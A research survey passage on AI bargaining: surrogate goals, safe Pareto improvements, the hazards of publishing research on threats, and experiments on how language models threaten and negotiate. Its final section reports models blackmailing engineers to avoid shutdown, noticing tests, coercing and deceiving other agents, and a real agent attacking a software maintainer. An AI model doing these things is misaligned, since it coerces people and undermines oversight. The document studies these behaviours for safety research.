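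However, "safe" here means safe only for the parties to the bargain, judged by their own goals. When A and B renegotiate to avoid using the doomsday device, both still attempt a takeover, and humans may not care much which of them wins. Someone who thinks B's values would produce a terrible future might even regret that the device didn't go off.

### Threats that miss the surrogate goal

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener targets it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann explains how private information can prevent this. Suppose Alice believes that killing her and making the sphere would each lower Bob's utility by 10. Bob alone knows that killing her would lower it by only 7, so he threatens her life instead of threatening to make the sphere.

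Alice could deflect his threat by taking a sphere that costs 7 as seriously as a death threat that she believes would cost 10. But this makes her easier to extort for threateners whose death threats really would cost 10, because they can now get the same concession with a threat that costs 7. The less Alice knows about threateners' costs, the more bargaining power she has to give up. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem for threateners who privately know what a threat would cost them, for example in reputation.

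Bob might also threaten to both kill Alice and make the sphere if he wants the largest threat possible. Baumann suggests that Alice should care more about larger spheres, with no upper limit, so that Bob can increase his threat by promising a bigger one. This removes one reason to add the death threat, though Bob may have others.

Bob must also believe that Alice cares about spheres. People usually infer what others value from how they act, but a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect Alice's behavior outside threats. If she never spends anything on preventing spheres, Bob may think she is pretending. Developers might solve this for AI systems by making the systems' goals open to inspection. If Bob doesn't believe Alice, he threatens her life as he would have anyway, so Baumann thinks this failure leaves her no worse off.

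*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can follow such a policy. Its 101 scenarios each pair an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

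Fine-tuning a model (training it further on examples) worked much better than simply instructing it to adopt the surrogate goal. So did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks, while fine-tuning and simple instructions sometimes had strong ones.

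The results suggest that developers can build the required responses into an AI system, at least when its only options are to give in or refuse. However, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was already old when they published. They also had to adjust the prompts because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as real ones. They measured only how targets respond, so their tests provide no evidence about whether threateners would switch to the surrogate goal.

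### Why settle for a safe improvement?

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a gap in the case for surrogate goals. Even if a surrogate goal is better for Alice than her default strategy, another option, such as committing to refuse all threats, may be better still. If she can make that commitment, it's unclear why she would choose a surrogate goal instead, or why Bob should expect her to.

DiGiovanni discusses two ways to close this gap. Researchers could look for a transformation that improves on any strategy, including a commitment to refuse. Renegotiation is an attempt at this, since even two stubborn parties would prefer a less destructive fight. Alternatively, agents could adopt surrogate goals before considering any other commitments. If Alice then commits to refusing threats and Bob carries one out anyway, he at least aims it at the sphere.

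Parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to use, which recreates the bargaining problem they wanted to solve. The theorem about fallback payoffs only partly solves this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results from November 2026 suggest that more powerful methods may make the disagreement worse. They generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. When the players could pay each other, safe improvements were much more common and the gains were larger, but the players generally found it harder to agree on one, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. Random payoffs may not resemble those in real disputes between AI systems, so the experiment is better evidence about how the methods compare than about how often any of them would work.

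The same authors also suggest involving an outsider. In one version of Chicken, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if both dare and to 6 otherwise. The players commit never actually to crash. If both write "dare", they instead pay the outsider the 24 points they saved, which hurts them as much as a crash would have. In return, the outsider pays them a fixed price in advance. An outsider who expects each player to dare one time in six would pay up to two-thirds of a point, which would raise the players' expected total from 5⅓ to as much as 6.

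This method could backfire if the players expected the sale. They could get a higher price by first committing to play recklessly, because the outsider would then expect a larger payout. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore have to assume that the players make no such commitments before the sale.

### When cheaper conflict leads to bolder demands

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off for any given strategies, but parties who expect to use one may choose different strategies. Similarly, insured people may take more risks, which economists call moral hazard.

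In the split-100 game, each AI system locks in a demand for 60 one time in nine. If both lock in, they fight and each loses 40. Suppose they adopt a method that replaces the fight with a mock fight, after which each gets 30. If their strategies stay the same, each gets about 49.8 on average instead of 48.9. But locking in is now less dangerous. If the other system locks in with probability *p*, staying flexible is worth 50 − 10*p*, as before, and locking in is worth 60 − 30*p*. In the new mixed equilibrium, *p* is one-half. Both systems lock in one time in four instead of one time in 81, and each gets only 45 on average. Both end up worse off, even though both use the method and it works as designed.

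The agreement in Chicken avoids this because it improves the other outcomes along with the crash, which keeps the trade-offs the same. A surrogate goal should avoid it too, since an agent that truly dreads the sphere has no reason to think the consequences of refusing a threat are now mild.

The people who build or choose the agent may still think so. DiGiovanni cites an objection along these lines from Vojtěch Kovařík. The theory treats the method as a surprise that arrives after everyone has settled how to bargain, but people who know about it could choose more aggressive agents long before any dispute begins. They might do so without noticing, for example by keeping whichever agents have done best when failed bargaining does little harm. Other parties would find this change hard to detect.

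Bolder demands do the most damage when made of parties that don't use the method. Suppose conflict costs a party 100 and happens 10 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 10. The method cuts the cost to 10 when both sides use it. The party then makes bolder demands of everyone, and conflict happens 30 percent of the time. Its expected loss is 3 against users but 30 against non-users. If a share *n* of its counterparts are non-users, its average loss is 3(1 − *n*) + 30*n*, which is more than the original 10 when *n* exceeds 7/27, or about 26 percent. If half of its counterparts use the method, its average loss is 16.5.

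Nobody has measured these quantities for AI systems, so the 26 percent is only an illustration. But it suggests that the methods could do the most harm early on, when few others have adopted them.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might prevent such harm. Participation independence means that a party makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the method. Foreknowledge independence means that a party makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. A party that demands 60 percent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that its counterpart wouldn't take part, meets the first condition but not the second.

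| The party's demands | Expected loss against users | Expected loss against non-users | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 10 | Both |
| Bolder against users only | 3 | 10 | Neither |
| Bolder against everyone | 3 | 30 | Participation independence |

Participation independence gives others a reason to join, because joining doesn't put them in a worse bargaining position than refusing would. DiGiovanni is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, although some researchers consider it important. For a funder worried about backfire, foreknowledge independence seems the more important of the two, because in this example it prevents losses against non-users from tripling.

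It is also harder to achieve. An AI system might satisfy it by adopting a surrogate goal before setting any demands, so that whatever sets the demands really cares about the threats that may follow. But Oesterheld has noted that this would not be enough if people had already spent years making many other decisions differently, including how to train their AI systems, because they expected to use surrogate goals.

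### Early decisions that could rule the methods out

DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda is mainly about preventing "lock-out", in which early decisions by people or AI systems make safe Pareto improvements impossible or unattractive later. A strict ban on value changes could make them impossible by ruling out surrogate goals. They could become unattractive if an AI system set high demands before adopting a surrogate goal. Its counterparts might then refuse to take part because the system had nothing at stake when it set its demands.

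Hasty commitments are dangerous, particularly in a commitment race, but waiting too long could also rule out surrogate goals if they work only when they come before other commitments. DiGiovanni warns that attempts to prevent lock-out could have large harmful side effects. In a version of the agenda posted to an online forum, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of interventions that "excessively delay commitments" which would have supported safe Pareto improvements. A model that had learned to put off every binding decision would pass a test for recklessness but might make such commitments too late.

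The Center plans to keep its interventions narrow and to ask AI companies only for easy steps that keep the methods available. It also plans to keep its benchmark of AI research ability on this topic private for now. It may produce a checklist of warning signs for developers and AI systems, though DiGiovanni concedes that a checklist may not help much if most of the risk comes from commitment races.

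He also suggests putting good explanations of safe Pareto improvements into AI training data. This could prevent mistakes made out of ignorance, but it would also teach models to expect conflict to be less damaging, which could make their demands bolder. Researchers could test for this by comparing a model's demands before and after it reads such material, including when its counterpart is unfamiliar with the methods.

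## Publishing research on threats: models and past cases

Researchers who find a better way to make threats credible, or a weakness in how AI systems respond to them, have to decide whether to publish. The Center on Long-Term Risk is keeping its benchmark private for now, but the theory of commitment races and surrogate goals is public. Both people building systems that make threats and people protecting the targets can read it, so the value of publishing depends largely on which group gains more.

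### Four ways that true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed many kinds, four of which are relevant to threats.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. The doomsday program from the negotiation over a successor AI is similar, since a competent programmer who has heard of it can probably work out the details.

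An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to something that people could already have known. There are countless ways to do harm, and attackers can learn where to look from what defenders worry about. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give two historical examples. Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, and Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons program. A paper explaining why threats of mass suffering work best against compassionate AI systems might similarly draw attackers to such threats, even if it contained no technique for making them.

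An enemy hazard arises when an opponent obtains information that makes it stronger. Bostrom describes a country with a large lead in military technology, whose secrets leak faster as the lead grows. More research may then leave the lead unchanged and only make both sides' weapons more destructive. Commitment techniques could leak in the same way from a cautious AI developer to a reckless one.

The fourth kind is a commitment hazard, in which learning something weakens a person's own ability to commit. A driver in the game of Chicken can win by wearing a blindfold, because the other driver then knows that the blindfolded driver can't swerve in time. Similarly, nobody can blackmail a target who doesn't know that the blackmailer has anything to reveal. Teaching targets about threats can therefore harm them. If an AI system deters threats by reliably ignoring them, training it to recognize and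 weigh them could remove that protection.

Bostrom's list describes how harm could happen, but he did not try to estimate how often it does. He accepted that thinking about a risk might do more harm than good, though he wrote that one "likes to believe" it usually does more good than harm.

### When everyone learns and everyone loses

Knowledge can leave everybody worse off even when it reaches everybody equally, so the risk in publishing is not only that one side will learn more than the other. *A knowledge curse*, by the economists Basu and Weibull (2024), shows this with a simple game. Two players each choose A or B. Their payoffs depend on whether the moon is in phase 1 or phase 2, and the two phases are equally likely.

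| Choices | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 4, 4 | 102, 102 | 53, 53 |
| First A, second B | 101, 1 | 1, 103 | 51, 52 |
| First B, second A | 1, 101 | 103, 1 | 52, 51 |
| Both choose B | 98, 98 | 2, 2 | 50, 50 |

At first nobody knows that the moon matters, so the players choose by average payoff. A is the better choice whatever the other player does, and both get 53 on average. Then a scientist discovers the effect of the moon. In phase 1, A is still better, so both players choose it and get 4. In phase 2, B is better, because it pays 103 instead of 102 against A and 2 instead of 1 against B. Both players switch to B and get 2. Their average payoff falls from 53 to 3, although nobody has gained a new action or a private advantage.

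Players in this game would also have a reason to keep learning about the moon. The first person to learn about it gets 53.5 on average, a gain of half a unit, and whoever they play against drops from 53 to 2.5. Learning adds half a unit however many others have learned, so informed players do better than uninformed ones at every stage. In Basu and Weibull's evolutionary version, informed players gradually take over the population while its average payoff sinks toward 3. If learning took more effort than the half-unit gain was worth, nobody would learn and everyone would go on getting 53. Publication makes learning easy, so in this game publication would cause the damage.

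Basu and Weibull also give an example closer to threats between AI systems. Two players dispute a prize worth 1, and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and the loser suffers damage of either 2 or 4, with equal probability. Players who know only the average damage, 3, each fight one time in three and get 1/3 on average. Players who know the actual damage fight half the time when it is 2 and a quarter of the time when it is 4, and their average payoff falls to 5/16. The drop is small, but it follows from these figures that fights rise from about 11 percent of encounters to about 16 percent. Research that helped AI systems recognize which conflicts would do little damage could have a similar effect.

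A new commitment device is a different kind of discovery because it adds an action. Basu and Weibull consider this case less surprising. They give the players in the first game a third action that has a higher payoff than A or B whatever the other player does. Both players choose it and receive 1 each.

They claim only that knowledge can have these effects, not that it usually does. They suggest that a government could require the socially desirable action or tax the undesirable one, or that people could agree in advance on what to do when such a discovery arrives. Sufficiently public-spirited players would not have the problem at all. If both players had bound themselves to do whatever was best for the pair, they would choose B in phase 1 and A in phase 2, and their average payoff would be 100. The discovery would then raise their payoff by 47 instead of lowering it by 50. This supports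 a version of differential progress in which researchers help establish rules for bargaining before they release findings that selfish players could exploit.

### One optimist among ten researchers

Even if all researchers in the field want to publish only what does good, they will publish some harmful findings by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such mistakes become more likely as more people are able to make them.

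Suppose ten researchers independently discover the same technique for proving commitments. Publishing it would be worth −1 to the world, but none of them knows this. Each estimates the value with a normally distributed error, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and publishes if the estimate is positive. A given researcher therefore publishes only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 15.9 percent. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.841 to the tenth power, or about 0.178, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 82 percent.

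The most optimistic of the ten decides for everyone, even though none of them is selfish and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues think something like this happened in the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War.

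If the ten researchers voted and respected the result, the chance of a majority favoring publication would be about 0.2 percent. Where a vote is impractical, each researcher could imagine how a vote would go, or require a more favorable estimate before publishing. In one version of the model, four people who can't communicate should each act only if their estimate is above 1.

These figures assume that the researchers make independent errors. In a field whose members share employers, funders and often moral views, their errors probably overlap. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of publication would be only 16 percent, but a vote would not reduce it, since they would all vote the same way. The vote may also leave out some of the most worried people. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who never acquired the ability because they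 thought acting was a bad idea. A researcher who left this field for fear of doing harm would be an example.

The same problem arises when any of the ten can block publication. If publishing would be worth +1, there would be an 82 percent chance that somebody blocked it. Requiring unanimous consent therefore biases the group against publishing as strongly as letting everyone decide alone biases it in favor.

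Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so an imagined vote among those people would have kept Ellsberg silent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the vote could include outsiders, who might have supported the leak. The comparison with research on threats seems weak anyway, because Ellsberg exposed what a government was hiding from its citizens, while publishing a new commitment technique doesn't expose any misconduct.

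### Who can use the knowledge, and how soon

Targets learn from publications too. If researchers publish a way to prove that a doomsday device is live, developers can teach their systems to demand that proof and dismiss bluffs. Some findings help almost nobody except targets and would-be peacemakers. One example is an explanation of why an AI system shouldn't bind itself before checking what others have done.

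Some argue that capable AI systems will find the dangerous ideas anyway. Lewis and colleagues show that this kind of reasoning depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, an easily discovered idea can be shared widely, because they probably know it or soon will. But publishing even an easy idea is risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers who would never have found it themselves. A mature AI system belongs in the first group, while a criminal who gives a weaker AI agent instructions for extortion belongs in the second. A paper could therefore add nothing to the danger from future superintelligences and still help people commit extortion now.

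Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from terrorists, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. Research on threats needs correction too. One researcher who proposed a solution to commitment races had to narrow it within days of posting it, which might have taken longer if only a few sympathetic colleagues had seen it.

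Whether these replies outweigh the hazards depends on timing as well as on how much each side gains. Suppose the dangerous early period of AI development lasts five years, and publishing a technique lets threateners carry out two more threats a year. Suppose publication also lets developers build a defense that prevents three threats a year but takes two years to finish. Over the five years, publication adds ten executed threats and prevents nine, so it does slightly more harm than good.

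In the same example, publication does more good than harm if threateners would have found the technique by themselves after two years and developers would have started on the defense only then. Publication adds only the four executed threats of the first two years, and it prevents six because the defense is ready two years sooner. If the defense took four years to build, publication would prevent only three and would again do more harm than good. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI systems, but researchers can ask how soon others would discover a particular finding and whether anyone is ready to build the defense.

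Publishing research on threats may help attackers more than defenders. A threatener needs only one working device, whereas a defense protects only the targets that adopt it. Some defenses, such as surrogate goals, may also have to be in place before a target makes other commitments. But a few companies may build most of the systems that matter, and researchers can tell those companies about a defense privately.

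Lewis and colleagues also suggest that, when an attack needs several pieces of information, the most hazardous to publish is the one attackers would have most trouble finding. It is already widely known that committing to carry out a threat makes it more credible. An AI system still has to convince a suspicious opponent that it is committed, which seems much harder. By this test, a working method for verifying commitments would be more hazardous to publish than another theoretical paper on why commitment matters.

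### Cold War nuclear strategy

Governments have used a published theory of threats before. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who had negotiated foreign aid in Europe, became interested in war as an especially violent form of bargaining. He spent a year at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mostly by the US Air Force, and published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. He argued that a country can make a threat more credible by limiting its own choices in advance, or by appearing irrational enough to carry it out.

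*Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006) describes what happened when the US government applied such ideas in Vietnam. In 1964 the defense official John McNaughton asked his old friend Schelling what kind of bombing would send North Vietnam the right signal. Schelling struggled to give a plausible answer, though he thought a campaign should last no more than a few weeks. The government bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 until the end of October 1968, gradually adding targets to increase the pressure, but failed to break its will to fight.

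The journalist Fred Kaplan criticized Schelling for this in a 1983 book and again in a 2005 article, excerpted by History News Network as *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*. He argued that Schelling had a crucial role in devising the strategy that drew the United States into the war. More broadly, Kaplan complained that social scientists too easily assume that neat theories describe the real world and can change it in measurable ways.

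However, this case is weaker evidence against publication than it seems. McNaughton got his advice from Schelling, a friend, and would have got it even if Schelling had published nothing. *Arms and Influence*, the book in which Schelling wrote most bluntly about the power to hurt, came out in 1966, months after the bombing began. Secrecy would have limited critics' access to the theory more than the Pentagon's.

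The same body of work also contributed to arms control. Schelling and Morton Halperin tried out chapters of *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on a seminar that included several future members of the Kennedy administration. Administration officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration, according to the historian David Atkinson's tribute in Epicenter, *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that American arms control experts' ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and eventually shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The treaty left both countries open to retaliation, so neither could expect to strike first and avoid a counterattack. In this case it was good that the opponent learned the theory, because mutual deterrence works better if both sides understand it.

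Thomas Wright suggested in the Belfer Center's *Schelling helped stop cold war turning very hot* that Schelling could justly have received the Nobel Prize for peace instead of economics. But Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that the search for a stable nuclear balance cannot by itself explain the arms control treaties. American and Soviet leaders also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany and other countries, and to contain growing discontent within their own alliances. The race to build more accurate and sophisticated weapons continued, and Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

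It is also unclear how much game theory influenced policy. In *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, Weintraub (2016) reviews two histories of the period and reports that by the 1960s RAND was more interested in other methods. Researchers working on peace and conflict resolution took up game theory, including Anatol Rapoport, who came to oppose the strategists who planned for nuclear war. This history weakens both the claim that the theory caused the bombing of Vietnam and the claim that it kept the Cold War from becoming open war. It also shows that publishing a theory can help its critics as well as its intended users.

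Like the Cold War, AI bargaining could involve a few powerful parties with reason to fear each other's commitments. But AI systems might be less able to correct their mistakes. American leaders had more than three years to see that the bombing of North Vietnam was failing, and they could stop it. An AI system that had bound itself to a similar strategy might be unable to stop. Schelling's ideas also influenced the war through officials who could have questioned them, whereas AI systems might absorb published strategies directly from their training data.

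### Secrecy about ransom insurance

Kidnap and ransom insurance is a much smaller case, but it is closer to how people ordinarily make and resist threats. Companies and wealthy families buy policies that reimburse them for ransom payments. Kidnappers who knew that a hostage had such a policy would ask for more, so insurers generally require customers to keep the policy secret.

The political economist Anja Shortland has studied the market for kidnap insurance, most fully in the book *Kidnap* (2019). In Shortland's account, insurers typically reimburse the customer afterward rather than paying the ransom themselves. They also provide experienced negotiators, who bargain slowly so that the kidnappers will believe they have got everything the family can raise. A quick, generous payment might free one hostage but would lead kidnappers to expect more for the next.

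In a simple model, secrecy about who has ransom insurance keeps ransoms down only while policies are rare. Suppose an ordinary family can raise $100,000 and an insured one can pay $1 million. Kidnappers can't tell them apart, and they get nothing if they insist on more than a family can pay. If one hostage in twenty is insured, insisting on $1 million brings in $50,000 on average, so the kidnappers do better by settling for $100,000. If more than one in ten is insured, they do better by holding out for $1 million, and uninsured hostages suffer because their families can't pay.

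Secrecy plausibly holds ransoms down, but the evidence is incomplete. Insurers combine it with skilled negotiators and limits on cover, so its effect is hard to isolate. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether insurance encourages kidnapping by guaranteeing that somebody will pay, or leads customers to take more risks.

Shortland's book explains how insurers negotiate, but they can still keep their customers' names secret. This suggests that researchers could publish general theory about threats while withholding details such as how much a given AI model will concede and which threats affect it most. But the comparison fails if AI systems can inspect each other closely, because a target might then be unable to hide how much it would concede. Surrogate goals, by contrast, have to be disclosed, because a threatener that doesn't know about such a goal has no reason to target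 it.

### What biosecurity's publication rules can offer

Biologists have had to manage dangerous findings for half a century. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a case of avoiding the unilateralist's curse, because researchers who could each have gone ahead alone waited for a joint decision.

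A later case shows the problems with starting too late. In 2011, two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals. An advisory board to the US government considered the papers only after the teams had submitted them, and recommended against publication. A moratorium and a long international dispute followed. By then one of the researchers had presented the work at a conference. Lewis and colleagues warn that arguing publicly over whether to release a finding draws attention to it and lets attackers learn which approaches experts fear most. They recommend making such decisions before the work begins where possible.

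RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, has turned this advice into a procedure. Under the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a project goes through the following steps:

1. While writing the proposal, researchers say whether the project is likely to produce hazardous information. If the answer is no, they skip most of the remaining questions.
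2. Once the project is under way, they complete a fuller assessment, normally within eight weeks and no later than the midpoint.
3. They score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, which together place the project in a risk category.
4. Managers and an independent review body weigh the risks against the benefits. They can let the project proceed, withhold sensitive methods or data, or in rare cases stop it.
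5. The researchers repeat the assessment at the end, and reviewers compare it with the first one.

RAND's staff tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of their own projects. These tests show that people can use the procedure, but not that it prevents misuse. The procedure relies heavily on self-regulation, which the framework acknowledges can fall short.

The early and repeated reviews would transfer well to research on threats. A project that starts by studying how to avoid reckless commitments could produce a better commitment device, and reviewers who saw only the proposal would miss the change. The quick exit for harmless projects matters too, because a small field can't spare months to review every theorem.

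The numerical scores would transfer less well. Biologists can compare a finding with known pathogens and past weapons programs. Nobody has comparable records of threats between advanced AI systems, so a score of 3 out of 5 for probability would mostly be a reviewer's guess. Biology also has practical barriers that slow misuse, such as the need for equipment and for laboratory skills that papers seldom convey, whereas using a bargaining strategy may require only software that can follow it. Reviewers could skip the scores and write down who could use the finding, what they still lack, and how soon a defense could be ready.

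An independent reviewer is particularly important where researchers and funders know each other so well, and at least some reviewers should come from outside the field. To avoid the bias that comes with unanimous consent, a majority should decide, rather than any single reviewer. The reviewers would also need options between full publication and silence. Lewis and colleagues mention checking who gets access to sensitive information, and choosing not to highlight the harmful uses of a result. For research on threats, these options might look like this:

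| Finding | Who probably gains most | Possible way to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to avoid hasty, irrevocable commitments | Targets and negotiators | Publish in full |
| A flaw in a method for deflecting threats | Threateners until someone fixes it, then targets | Tell the people using the method first, and publish once they have had time to fix it |
| Which threats make a particular AI model give in | Threateners | Give the details to the model's developer and publish the general result |
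| A working way to prove commitments to a suspicious opponent | Unclear | Hold an outside review before building it |

The third row is the easiest to defend because it resembles what insurers already do and keeps most of the scientific value. The fourth is the hardest because a reviewer could not tell from the mathematics whether peacemakers or threateners would use the proof first.

Withholding findings also makes decisions harder for funders, since a donor can't easily check an unpublished argument that a project is safe to support. Reviewers could reduce this problem by setting a date to reconsider each finding they hold back. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more or less hazardous as technology changes. A list of the threats that work on one AI model may be of little use to a threatener once the developer has retired the model, and other researchers could then use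 the list to check the original results.

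## Experiments on how AI models threaten and bargain

Experiments can measure how current AI models behave, while game theory cannot predict how often AI systems will make threats or refuse them. Most experiments since 2025 put language models into invented situations, such as an office, a negotiation or a nuclear crisis. A few change the text that models are trained on, which comes closer to testing whether writing about threats could backfire.

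### Blackmail in simulated workplaces

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that models from many developers, including its own Claude models, sometimes did serious harm in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, models blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the highest rate was 96 percent, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic designed the scenario to bring out blackmail, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use.

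Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has gone through the same test without blackmailing anyone. Anthropic attributes this to changes in training, which it tried on Claude Sonnet 4 and evaluated with three tests of this kind. Training the model on examples in which it resisted similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well. Because those examples looked nothing like the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

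A perfect score can also mean that a model detected the test. Anthropic left the full results of its blackmail tests out of the document it published with Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, because the model often remarked that it was being tested and the company did not trust the results to represent real behavior. The perfect scores since Haiku 4.5 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

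*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. It tested four models with two ways of prompting them to reason, running each combination three times per scenario, for 48 runs in all. No model committed either offense, though some answers reached the length limit while the model was still arguing against blackmail. Each model had only six runs per scenario, so a model that blackmailed people a fifth of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of not doing so in any of them. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

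Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new failures in 14 more recent models from six companies. They found several, such as a model helping a user hide a suspicious payment from investors, but the main ones did not involve threats. They estimated how often failures occurred from 20 runs per model, which is enough to show that a failure recurs but not to rank the models. They also kept adjusting the scenarios until some model failed.

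The same report describes a case outside the laboratory. An autonomous AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a programming library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision. This was coercion of a real person, though not strictly a threat, because the agent attacked him without threatening to do so first.

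### Threats and commitments between AI agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. They told the first assistant to negotiate fairly with the second, or to persuade, deceive or coerce it. When told to coerce, the first assistant also had tools to penalize the other side. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per instruction for each of 18 pairings of models. When told to negotiate fairly, the first assistant got its preferred time in only 2.7 percent of negotiations.

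| Instruction | Preferred time | Another time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.8% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% |

When the instruction was to coerce, the assistants almost never compromised. The first assistant won far more often, but so many negotiations collapsed that its average result hardly improved. Most of the collapses happened when the second assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The coercion runs also allowed only eight messages instead of twelve, which may have inflated the number of collapses.

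These figures measure the effect of an instruction to coerce, not the effect of threats. Across the study, including settings where one agent had to approve the other's work, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in only 17 of 2,221 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. Other models made threats much more often. To learn how often threats succeed, a funder would need results for only the negotiations in which an agent made one.

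Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studied much higher stakes. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 or so actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Threats and attacks at the nuclear level seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 such moves with an observable response, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 percent of them. The share was 18 percent after moves that went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, from a token one to surrender, but none ever did.

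In the earlier example, a technique quadrupled the number of threats and made executed threats rarer only if targets refused less than 7.5 percent of the time. Payne's players stood firm about three-quarters of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the nuclear moves were attacks with no demand attached. Still, these games don't support the hope that targets would nearly always give in. The players may have been more stubborn because every game had a declared winner and the prompts described one side's leader as willing to take risks.

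Payne also reports that credibility sometimes sped up escalation. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each model played itself only once, and the two games used different scenarios, so the model or the scenario might have mattered more than credibility.

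GPT-5.2's behavior seemed to depend on time pressure. It lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, often by escalating suddenly near the end. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

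Tests of binding commitments have more encouraging results. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models make over 50,000 decisions in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They scored each outcome from 0, if everybody acted selfishly, to 100, if everybody cooperated. Without any way to commit, the models averaged 7. The average rose to 80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to certain actions, and to 70 when they could hand their decisions to a mediator with a published plan. Repeating the game raised it to 59, and showing players each other's records raised it less.

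In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) likewise found that agents cooperated better with contracts than with ordinary trading. Models can also play a simple version of the program games from the theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted Python programs that could read the opponent's code, and some of the programs adapted to it.

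Language models can already use commitments to cooperate, at least in small games. CoopEval offers no evidence about commitments used to threaten, because every commitment in it was voluntary for both parties. A contract, for example, took effect only if the players accepted it. An experiment on threats would have to let one player bind itself without the other's consent, as a threatener does.

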